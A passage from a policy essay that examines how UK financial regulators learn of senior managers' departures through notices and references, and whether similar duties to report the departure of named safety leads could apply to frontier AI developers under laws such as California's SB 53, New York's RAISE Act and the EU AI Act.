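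The FCA has also had trouble with confidentiality internally. In 2024, two former employees alleged that its chair, Ashley Alder, had failed to keep their identities confidential after they wrote to him as whistleblowers. The FCA's *Senior independent director review into whistleblowing concerns* found that he hadn't followed the FCA's policy exactly. These cases were internal to the FCA, but they may still worry a senior manager who is thinking of reporting a bank.

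### Could the regulators simply ask?

The FCA's departure rules don't provide for an exit interview, which would be the obvious way to get a departing manager's side. They don't require supervisors to offer a conversation or the manager to attend one. The FCA's whistleblowing report includes no count of such conversations.

Supervisors can still invite a leaver to talk. The Financial Services and Markets Act also lets the regulators require a firm's former officers and employees to provide specified information or documents, and investigators appointed by a regulator can require former officers to attend and answer questions. But a regulator would normally need some reason to use these powers, and a Form C that records only a resignation doesn't provide one.

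If the FCA interviewed every departing head of compliance and chief risk officer, a firm could not tell from the meeting alone whether the person had complained. With volunteers, a firm that learns of a meeting can guess what it was about if only people with complaints come forward. Some leavers would use the interview to settle scores, and most would probably have little to report, so supervisors would have to spend time working out which concerns were genuine.

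### How much the FCA can learn from a leaver

For the head of compliance who resigns over the expansion plan, the possible routes to the regulator look like this:

| Route | Whose account | Compulsory? | What reaches the FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form C | The firm's | Yes | That she resigned, and anything adverse about her |
| Regulatory reference | The firm's | Yes, if another regulated firm properly asks | Normally nothing directly |
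| Conduct Rule 4 | Hers | Yes, while she is in the role | Whatever she should reasonably know it would want |
| Handover note | Hers | No | Nothing, unless the FCA asks for it |
| Internal whistleblowing channel | Hers | No | Whatever the firm decides to escalate |
| Report to the FCA | Hers | No | Her full account |

How much the FCA learns from a departing manager therefore depends largely on whether she chooses to talk. Rule 4 requires her to disclose what the FCA would expect to know, but she has to judge what that includes, and she may be negotiating her exit at the time.

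The FCA can still get some evidence about a firm by counting its notices. If three heads of compliance resign from the same firm in two years, supervisors can see the pattern even if nobody explains it, and can then ask the firm and the leavers what happened. They can learn almost nothing from a single resignation, and a small firm may have only one head of compliance in a decade.

She also has a practical reason to stay quiet. If she applies for another senior job in finance within six years, the new employer must request a reference from the firm she reported.

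## Do departure notifications and references work, and what do they cost?

Most of the evidence on whether departure notices and references work is opinion, usually from financial firms and usually about the SMCR as a whole. It doesn't establish that either duty has reduced misconduct. The costs are easier to estimate. The FCA's projections imply that firms spend about £430 million a year on the regime, and in October 2026 the regulators proposed to cut that by roughly half.

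The duties could be said to work if firms send the notices and references they owe, if recipients make better decisions, or if misconduct falls. The first does not guarantee the second, because a firm can send a complete reference on time to an employer that hires the candidate anyway.

### Do firms comply?

The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) drew on interviews with people in the industry. It found that banks had made a real effort to put the regime into practice, but that many couldn't explain what a breach of the Conduct Rules would look like in their own business.

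Interviews are a weak test of compliance because bankers want to sound diligent to their regulator. The finding about breaches is more credible because it made the banks look bad. That finding also matters for references, because a firm that can't recognise a breach may in good faith tick "No" to the question about discipline.

The best-documented complaint about references is that they arrive late. In response to a 2023 discussion paper, firms told the regulators that waiting for references delayed recruitment, so the FCA shortened the normal reply time in April 2026. The FCA says some firms also asked for a digital system and for fewer jobs to need a reference. The complaint doesn't show how many references were late, or whether the senders had broken the rule, since a firm with a complicated case may take longer.

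Fines would be a poor way to count breaches of either duty. The FCA can notice a missing Form C fairly easily, for example when another firm applies for approval of someone who still appears to hold the old job. A Form C that leaves out an investigation is much harder to spot.

False references are even harder to detect, because they go to the hiring firm rather than the regulator. Complaints will tend to reveal references that are too harsh rather than too kind, because a candidate has every reason to keep quiet about a reference that leaves out a disciplinary warning. The hiring firm may never find out about the omission.

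The FCA could measure compliance more directly. Firms already report disciplinary action for breaches of the Conduct Rules, so the FCA could take a sample of those reports, find the people who have since moved to other regulated firms, and ask for the references written about them. The share of references that left out the discipline would be much better evidence of compliance than interviews.

### Does the information change anyone's decision?

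The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, the firms were judging their own industry and answering a question from their supervisor. They were also judging the whole regime, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of notifications and references. A chief executive may, for example, behave more carefully because a written statement now sets out her responsibilities.

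Later consultations produced similar answers. The FCA (2025) reported that respondents to the 2023 discussion paper widely supported the regime and generally agreed that it was meeting its objectives. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes a widespread wish to streamline the regime without undermining its benefits.

Consultation respondents are self-selected. About 90 organisations responded to the FCA's 2025 consultation, and nearly all were financial firms, trade bodies or their advisers. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests, was one of the few exceptions. Firms bear the regime's costs, so their support for its aims is some evidence in its favour. But they are badly placed to say whether customers are safer, and they have an obvious interest in reducing those costs.

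Their views on certification were much less favourable. HM Treasury received 58 responses to its own consultation in 2025, and a significant majority wanted certification removed from the Act. They saw it as a burden and saw no clear evidence that it improved accountability or protected consumers. Large firms said they carried out thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate itself a formality.

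This doesn't necessarily count against references. A firm could find the yearly renewal of certificates pointless and still want to know whether a new trader's last employer had disciplined him. A small number of respondents thought any replacement for certification should improve the clarity and process of references between firms, which suggests they wanted to keep references.

The FCA received feedback that its reference template may not bring out adverse information about people, which limits its usefulness. It responded with the April 2026 guidance on unfinished investigations. The firms that receive uninformative references also write them, and each wants the others to be candid but has good legal reasons to be cautious itself. Guidance can reassure a firm that wants to disclose something, but it gives a reluctant firm little reason to do so.

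The effects of successful references would also be hard to observe. If a bank withdraws a job offer after reading one, the candidate doesn't appear on its staff. Some people with bad records may never apply, because they know what their old employer would have to disclose. Hiring firms could, with little effort, record how often a reference changed their decision. That count would be useful, though it would miss people who were deterred from applying.

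The effect on supervision is just as hard to observe from outside. A minority of respondents to the Treasury worried that supervisors would lose insight if they saw less of the turnover in senior roles, so at least some people in the industry believe that supervisors learn from this turnover. Examples of supervisors acting on a Form C, or a count of such cases, would be needed to show how much they learn.

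### Does misconduct fall?

The effect on misconduct is hard to measure even with good data. If disciplinary cases doubled after a firm joined the regime, its staff might be behaving worse, or the firm might be acting on misconduct it used to ignore.

Banks and insurers had to follow the full reference rules from March 2017, while most solo-regulated firms joined the regime in December 2019. A researcher could compare how often people with disciplinary records found new jobs in each group between those dates. The result would be suggestive at best, because banks differ from mortgage brokers in many other ways, several parts of the regime arrived together, and the pandemic began within months of the second date.

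The most relevant large study of rehiring is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), in which the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru followed all registered US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They used public records from BrokerCheck, a website run by the industry's self-regulator, FINRA. Their definition of misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory sanctions, and dismissals over allegations of wrongdoing.

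About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Past conduct therefore helps to predict future conduct, which supports the basic case for references.

Employers did punish misconduct, but other employers partly undid the punishment:

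| What happened within a year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, joined another firm in the industry | 44% | 52% |

By these figures, about 73% of advisers who committed misconduct were still in the industry a year later, compared with about 91% of other advisers. Firms that hired advisers with misconduct records tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff, and they paid less. The economists suggest that some firms specialise in serving unsophisticated customers, who don't check an adviser's record.

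This fits poorly with the theory behind British references. The 2015 review of the bond, currency and commodity markets attributed "rolling bad apples" largely to new employers not knowing people's records. In the American data, any employer could look up an adviser's record for free, and many still hired advisers with bad ones. Information prevents a bad hire only if the hiring firm cares about it or someone makes the firm care.

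British rules put more pressure on the hiring firm, which must decide whether the person is fit and proper and can be asked by a regulator to justify the decision. A reference can also contain information that would never appear on BrokerCheck, such as a written warning for a breach that harmed no customer. The American results may therefore understate the effect references can have in Britain.

The study can't settle that because it didn't compare markets with and without disclosure. If their records had been secret, 60% of the dismissed advisers might have found new jobs, in which case publishing the records did a lot of good. The data also end before the British regime began and mostly concern people who sell to the public. Heads of compliance and chief risk officers have few customers who could complain about them, and their job market is much smaller.

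*When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), by the same economists, found that after misconduct, women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. Differences in the type of misconduct didn't explain the gap. The British template mainly covers the discipline a firm imposed. If British firms also punish some groups more harshly for the same conduct, their references will pass that unfairness on to the next employer.

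### What the regime costs

EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects its October 2026 proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend complying with the SMCR. Firms must therefore spend about £434 million a year now, and would still spend about £204 million under the proposals.

That total covers everything from training to criminal records checks, and departure notices and references are probably a small part of it. If 20,000 of the 139,000 certified staff change firms each year, each needs two references, and each reference costs £250 in staff time, references would cost £10 million a year, or a little over 2% of the total. These inputs are guesses, but even if the true cost were four times as high, it would be less than a tenth of the total.

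Yearly certification is a more likely source of large costs because it applies to everyone in a certified role, whether or not they change jobs. The 139,000 people perform about 261,000 certified functions, or nearly two each. The FCA had already removed some of this duplication in July 2026 by ending separate certification for overlapping functions, which it expected to cut the number of certified roles by around 15%.

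Disputed exits cost far more than routine ones. A firm may need lawyers, an investigator and several weeks of a manager's time before it can write a two-paragraph notification or reference. A compliance budget also doesn't include what a person loses when an unfair reference keeps them from getting a job.

Another drawback is the wait for approval. According to the FCA's figures, senior managers rarely wait long for a decision. But Salem and Borley (2026), in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, complain that the regulators start counting only when they consider an application complete, and that they call applications incomplete to give themselves more time. This complaint is about licences for firms, but if the FCA treats applications for senior managers the same way, its figures understate the wait.

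### What the regulators proposed in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, the FCA and PRA opened consultations on the second phase of their review of the SMCR. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the proposals as a way to support growth by significantly reducing the number of roles that face enhanced checks from regulators. EconoTimes describes three main changes:

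- **Certification.** Formal certification would end for about 139,000 people. Firms would still have to check that relevant employees are competent and suitable and meet conduct standards.
- **Approval.** For some senior roles at dual-regulated and enhanced firms, the firm would notify the regulator of an appointment without having to seek approval first. It would still have to vet the candidate. The appointee would still be a senior manager, subject to the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' Conduct Rules.
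- **Discipline.** For most staff who are covered only by the basic Conduct Rules, the regulator would hear only about disciplinary cases that led to dismissal or a final written warning, and firms could take as long as 14 months to report them. Senior managers and some other employees would stay under separate reporting requirements.

The regulators' main reason is cost. The government, the FCA and the PRA share a goal of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. The government had published that goal by July 2025, but in April 2026 the FCA was still gathering evidence on how much the regime cost. The projected saving is 53%, just above the target. The timing and the close match are reasons to look closely at the estimate's assumptions, though they don't show that it's wrong.

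The FCA puts the net benefit at £1.91 billion over ten years, after one-off transition costs of £61.7 million, which firms would recover in about three months. Ten years of savings, discounted at the Treasury's usual rate of 3.5%, come to very close to £1.91 billion after subtracting the transition costs, so the FCA seems to have left out any cost from extra misconduct or treated it as negligible. Extra misconduct would have to cause roughly £220 million of harm a year to cancel the projected gain.

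The FCA accepts that less oversight could raise risk by leaving the regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. It relies on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability to limit that risk.

The accountability rules mostly operate after something has gone wrong, whereas approval can keep an unsuitable person out. Law360 reported lawyers' warnings that notification could let "bad apples" through. Some respondents to the Treasury had already said that a group's headquarters could press a firm to appoint someone unsuitable, with no objective outsider to check the decision. The American study supports this concern, since the firms most willing to hire people with bad records were often those with the most misconduct.

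*FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurance businesses in the Lloyd's market, called for faster implementation of the changes. Its members would save money as soon as certification ended, while any harm from weaker vetting would probably take years to appear.

The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and the new rules could take effect later that year.

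### How the proposals would affect notices and references

The proposals would change what notices and references can tell people, even if nobody rewrote the forms.

| Proposal | What happens now | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| End certification | A refusal to certify someone as fit and proper goes into their reference | Below senior manager level, there may be no formal finding to report |
| Notify some appointments | The regulator checks the candidate before approving the appointment | The regulator may look at an old Form C only after the firm has chosen the person |
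| Report fewer disciplinary cases | Firms report formal written warnings, suspensions, dismissals and pay cuts for breaches | The regulator would no longer learn of many lesser penalties |

The change to appointments matters most for Form C. When a new firm applies for someone's approval today, the regulator can check the application against any allegations in their old Form C. If the new firm only has to notify the regulator, that check could come too late or not happen at all.

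The regulators could avoid this under the planned legislation. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Bill would let them decide which appointments need only a notice based on the individual's characteristics, including existing or previous approvals. It would also let them specify matters that stop a notice from taking effect. They could therefore require full approval for anyone whose last senior job ended with a qualified Form C. This would affect few people, so most of the projected saving would remain.

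How much the next employer learns about an employee's disciplinary record depends largely on whether the regulators narrow the reference rules along with the reporting rules. Suppose a broker gives an employee a first written warning for carelessness with customers' money. Under the proposals, the broker might not have to report the warning to the FCA. If the reference rules stayed as they are, the broker would still have to tell the next employer, which seems reasonable because that employer needs the information more than the FCA does. If the regulators narrowed both sets of rules, the broker would tell the next employer only if it considered the warning relevant to the person's fitness.

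Fewer reports would also make the duties harder to evaluate. A regulator checking references against disciplinary records would have fewer records to use, and some would be more than a year old.

The FCA may also abolish the public Directory. Mondaq's *senior managers and certification regime reforms* lists removing it among the changes the FCA intended to make in the second phase if the Treasury's reforms went ahead. By April 2026, the FCA was saying only that it would consider the Directory's future. If it abolishes the Directory, customers will lose the protection from fraud that prompt departure entries provide, unless something replaces it.

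### The bill behind the proposals

The regulators can't end statutory certification by themselves. They need Parliament to pass the Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026, which would:

- repeal the sections of the Act that require firms to certify staff;
- allow notices in place of approval for senior roles that the regulators choose;
- cut the regulators' deadline for deciding the remaining applications from three months to two;
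- remove the Act's requirements on statements of responsibilities, and let the regulators write their own;
- bring appointed representatives into the SMCR.

Firms would have to use a notice where one is available, so a cautious firm couldn't ask for full approval just to get a second opinion on a candidate.

The Bill would repeal section 64C, which contains the definition of disciplinary action that the reference template also uses. The regulators would need to define the term in their own rules, and a narrower definition would reduce what firms have to disclose in references.

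The Bill would also let a firm request a time limit or condition on a senior manager's approval without the formal warning notices that now accompany one. Simmons & Simmons explain that firms had worried about the stigma of time-limited or conditional approvals. References must mention these limits, so a future employer would need to find out whether the regulator had imposed the limit because it doubted the person or the firm had requested it for a temporary appointment.

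The Bill mainly gives the regulators discretion. According to its explanatory notes, they could set new requirements for staff below senior manager level, and some firms told the Treasury they feared the replacement would be just as onerous. The government intends the repeal to take effect at the same time as the new rules, so that there is no gap.

In July 2026, Simmons & Simmons thought the Bill could become law by the end of the year but warned that political changes at Number 10 might delay it. Parliament was still considering it in early November. The government concluded after further legal analysis that the regulators can already reduce the number of senior roles without the Bill, and they can also amend their own rules on references. A delay would therefore keep certification in place for longer but wouldn't stop the regulators from improving the reference template.

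## Which laws and named safety roles at AI developers could such rules build on?

As of December 2026, none of California, New York or the EU requires an AI developer to report that the person in charge of safety has left. The UK had no law aimed at AI developers in mid-2026. Some of what a duty to report such departures would need already exists. New York will require large developers to register from January 2027, an EU code describes senior roles for managing risk, and several developers have created their own safety posts.

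Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety lead here means a named person at one of these companies who is formally responsible for the safety of its models.

### What the SMCR relies on

Form C works because the rest of the regime supports it. A financial firm needs the regulator's permission to operate, so it has a strong reason not to ignore the regulator, and supervisors who know the firm can follow up a worrying notice.

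| What the SMCR relies on | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Registration in New York from January 2027, with no test of whether the developer is fit to operate |
| A regulator with supervisors | The European Commission's AI Office, and a new office in New York's financial regulator |
| Designated roles | Suggested roles in the EU's voluntary code, and posts that developers created themselves |
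| A conduct code for individuals | None in these rules |
| Penalties | Fines on companies, but none aimed at a safety lead personally |

The US federal government may already have something like a licensing system for models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, says the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the system a "de facto licensing regime" in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and expects it to be arbitrary and burdensome.

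Even if both critics are right, this is a poor basis for requiring developers to report departures. The government is deciding whether to allow a particular model, and a developer can't have a clear duty to report staff changes under criteria that nobody has published.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including its "internal governance practices". The law doesn't require those practices to put a particular person in charge.

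A developer has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Large developers also send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning anyone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include nearly every safety lead. Developers can't retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

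The definition is useful because it depends on what people do rather than their job titles. But the developer doesn't have to give the state a list of covered employees, so the state has no way of knowing when one leaves.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to the SMCR because a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer it and oversee AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

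The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It also requires them to pay a share of the oversight office's costs, much as British financial firms fund the FCA. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, although the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

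The statement must name three contacts. The first receives inquiries from the office and other government bodies. This is a much smaller job than running safety, and a developer could give it to a lawyer who has never worked on a model. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if there is a "material change" to its information. The Act doesn't specify whether a contact's departure is a material change, but the developer would be wise to file again because the name on file would be wrong. The Act doesn't require the developer to explain why the person left.

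The office's power to make rules matters more. It can consider extra reporting requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency, consistent with the Act's purpose. A rule requiring developers to name a safety lead and report when that person leaves might fit within that power. A developer could object that the legislature asked only for contacts and that the office is inventing a new kind of regulation.

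The legislative history would help the developer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The 2026 amendment replaced that version with text modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance and have a senior officer sign a yearly statement.

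Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026. The act requires an outside auditor to assess how the developer designates and empowers senior personnel, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. An auditor who found that the top safety job had been empty for months would have good reason to mention it. But the audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and a yearly audit could come long after the person in that job leaves.

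All of these state laws could also lose force if Congress passes a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 specified preemption of state law in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessors the new system would need. A similar federal law could remove New York's registration rule before a comparable rule replaced it.

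### The EU describes the roles

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

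The Act doesn't require the provider to name a safety lead. The roles appear in a code of practice that providers can choose to follow as a way of complying. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask a provider to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and describe an arrangement that would satisfy this:

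- **Oversight:** a board committee or an independent body.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run those activities.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks that the rest is working.

The jobs on this list are much the same as those the SMCR designates in British banking. The executive in charge of monitoring is close to a bank's chief risk officer, and both are separate from the staff who generate revenue. A legislator who wanted to designate safety leads could start from this list.

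A provider that signs the code must give the AI Office its safety framework, including how it has allocated these responsibilities, and any updates to it. The AI Office may therefore know that the chief risk officer monitors systemic risk. If the chief risk officer resigns and someone else takes the title, the allocation hasn't changed, and the code doesn't separately require the provider to report the departure.

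OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Signing was voluntary and Meta declined, but it still has to comply with the Act.

### The UK has the model but no regulator

British ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through each sector's existing regulators. Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of UK policy, argues that this is no longer enough. In a mid-2026 essay, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, he points out that the UK's AI Security Institute can test models and advise the government but can't compel developers to cooperate. It also has no powers to respond if it finds a serious risk.

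In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed the UK's first dedicated AI minister in July 2026, according to the University of Salford's *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister* (2026). Having a minister does not remove the need for a regulator, though the minister can propose one.

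Some people fear that developers would share less with the institute if a regulator could use the information against them. In his essay, Ritchie takes this concern seriously and would keep the institute and the regulator apart, with strict limits on what they share. On that design, departure notices should go to the regulator, because they are about accountability. The institute already deals with the developers, but it depends on good relations with the people whose departures the notices would describe.

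### The White House accord

The most recent commitments are in a voluntary two-page US accord, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the other three layers and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

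The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

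The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the reports stay within the company. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Each internal team will presumably need a head, so all six companies would have a comparable post by January. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did that, the head of the internal team would be an obvious person to designate. For now, a company could lose that person without telling anyone outside and still have kept its promise to form a team.

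| Rule | Does it name a responsible individual? | Who receives reports? | Must the developer report a departure? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only contacts for inquiries | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Perhaps, if replacing a contact is a "material change" | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
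| EU AI Act | No safety lead | AI Office | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | It describes roles | AI Office | No | Only as a chosen way of complying with the Act |
| UK policy in mid-2026 | No | Nobody has to receive any; the AI Security Institute works by agreement | No | No |
| White House accord | No | A committee of the company's own board | No | No |

### The posts that developers created themselves

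The clearest example of a named safety role is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The company created the post in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together approve relevant decisions to train or deploy models. The officer also oversees whether the company gives the policy enough resources, receives staff reports of possible breaches, which can be anonymous, and must promptly tell the board about breaches that pose a material level of catastrophic risk.

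On paper, that is more power than many heads of compliance have. The first officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024, and Anthropic announced the change itself. Both men stayed at the company, but a British bank would still have had to notify the regulator of a move like this.

Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer. Under the EU code, someone who runs research would own the risk and couldn't also be the executive who independently monitors it. Having a co-founder in the post helps because he is hard to fire and the chief executive will probably listen to him. An outsider would be more independent but easier to ignore.

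Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The head of preparedness leads much of the technical work on measuring these dangers but has no veto under the framework.

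Three people took the job in under two and a half years. Aleksander Madry started in October 2023, and OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and had left the post by mid-2025. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 and filled it in February 2026 with someone from Anthropic, a direct competitor. In finance, regulatory references cover this kind of move.

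Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of future, much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. Outsiders learned his reasons because he chose to write on social media that safety had taken a back seat to products. They learned much less from Madry's move, even though Madry's job was closer to a designated compliance role.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. In April 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures for very advanced AI. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council, with two chairs, reviews research and projects against the company's principles. If a council chair left, a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as losing a safety lead. Councils also make it easier for individuals to avoid blame, as committees did in banking before the SMCR.

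The companies chose to create these posts and can also weaken them. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that all three developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments. Anthropic has revised its scaling policy several times since 2024.

SB 53 makes that a little harder. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. Suppose its framework says that a safety officer must approve every major release. If the officer resigns and the company makes a major release with nobody in the post, it has probably broken its framework. It could rewrite the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

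So a voluntary post can become partly enforceable once the developer writes it into the framework. The weakness is that a cautious lawyer will see that the simplest way to avoid breaking a promise about a safety officer is to leave the post out of the framework.

### Regulating the company or the model

A duty to report departures makes sense only if the law regulates the developer as an organisation. Many AI rules instead attach duties to individual models that used enough computing power or have certain capabilities. But a safety lead usually works on several models at once, including some that the company hasn't released, so her resignation can't be tied to any one of them.

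Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that today's systems get their abilities from a baseline model, the software around it and computing power together. A regulator that examines only the baseline model may therefore miss what the finished system can do, which is an independent reason to prefer rules for the company.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a fuller case in a proposal for "entity-based" regulation, which applies to companies that meet some test of size or AI spending. The proposal notes that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms build them. People also disagree about what the risks are and when they will arrive, so one of the main tasks of regulation is to reduce that uncertainty. Knowing who runs safety at each company, and when they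 leave, would help to do this at little expense.

Cost is also much less of a problem than in finance because there are few firms. If ten firms each had ten designated roles, the regime would cover 100 people, far fewer than the SMCR does.

It is hard to decide which companies such rules should cover. California and New York set thresholds for both a model's computing power and a company's revenue, but a revenue test misses well-funded companies that don't sell anything. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's control team with Leike, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which by 2025 had raised billions of dollars without releasing a product. A company like that could train a very capable model while its revenue remained too low for most of the duties in either law to apply. Research spending would be a better test, but the rule would need to count affiliates together, as the revenue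 tests already do, so that a company couldn't avoid it by splitting its spending between them.

### Should individuals answer to a regulator?

Recent proposals for frontier AI mostly concern companies. Ritchie wants a new regulator and mandatory testing before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal minimum standards for each developer's safety framework. Neither makes a British-style senior managers regime its main demand. The American bills that would have designated senior staff fell well short of such a regime because they included no approval of candidates and no conduct code.

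The UK already applies a small part of the SMCR's approach to technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, when the communications regulator, Ofcom, requests information from a platform, it can require the platform to name a senior manager responsible for the response. The manager can be prosecuted if the platform doesn't comply with the request and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. A frontier AI law could borrow that provision without adopting the rest of the SMCR.

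The best argument for going further is the one that persuaded Parliament after 2008. When a group recommends, an executive decides and a committee oversees, each can blame the others after an accident. Naming one person for each responsibility gives that person a reason to object in writing beforehand. It may also give a safety lead more influence, because a chief executive will think harder about overruling someone who is personally answerable to a regulator.

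That last effect depends on whom the law names. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on a release. A law that named only the head of preparedness would put the liability on someone who can't stop a release, and good candidates might refuse the job. The SMCR avoids this by designating the chief executive as well, and an AI version would need to do the same.

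Deciding what a safety lead should have done is a harder problem. When a bank regulator applies the duty of responsibility, it can compare a manager with hundreds of others in the same job under detailed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what would make federal regulation function under OpenAI's proposal doesn't exist yet, including methods for measuring dangerous capabilities. Penalising safety leads for missing a standard that nobody has written would be unfair, and it would mostly teach them to document everything and avoid making commitments.

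To apply a duty to report departures, the regulator only needs to know who held the post and when they left. It doesn't need a view on how they should have done the job, so the duty could come years before personal liability.

### Who answers for a bank's use of AI

The SMCR already covers financial firms' use of AI, which is separate from applying similar rules to AI developers. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, one of its senior managers is accountable for the lending, including the part the model does. UK regulators consulted on creating a separate senior manager responsibility for AI, and the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability*.

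That settles who is responsible inside the bank, but it doesn't cover the company that built the model unless that company is also a regulated financial firm. The FCA gets a Form C if the bank's head of lending resigns, but the SMCR gives it no right to be told if the developer's safety lead resigns because the model behaves dangerously. The bank may find out about that resignation from the news.

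## Could AI developers be required to report the departure of named safety leads?

A law could require AI developers to report when a named safety lead leaves, and complying would take little work because so few people hold these jobs. But if a government copied the FCA's rules unchanged, its regulator would usually learn very little about a safety lead's resignation, and learn it too late. The FCA built its early-warning system to identify people who may be unfit for their jobs, whereas when a safety lead resigns in protest, the regulator mainly needs to know what she was protesting about.

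### One resignation under the FCA's rules

Suppose a safety lead runs a frontier developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. The company plans to release a model on Tuesday 9 March 2027. She thinks her team needs another month to find out how much the model could help with cyberattacks. The chief executive disagrees, and the safety lead resigns with immediate effect on Monday 1 March. Assume the FCA's departure rules apply to the company and she holds a designated role.

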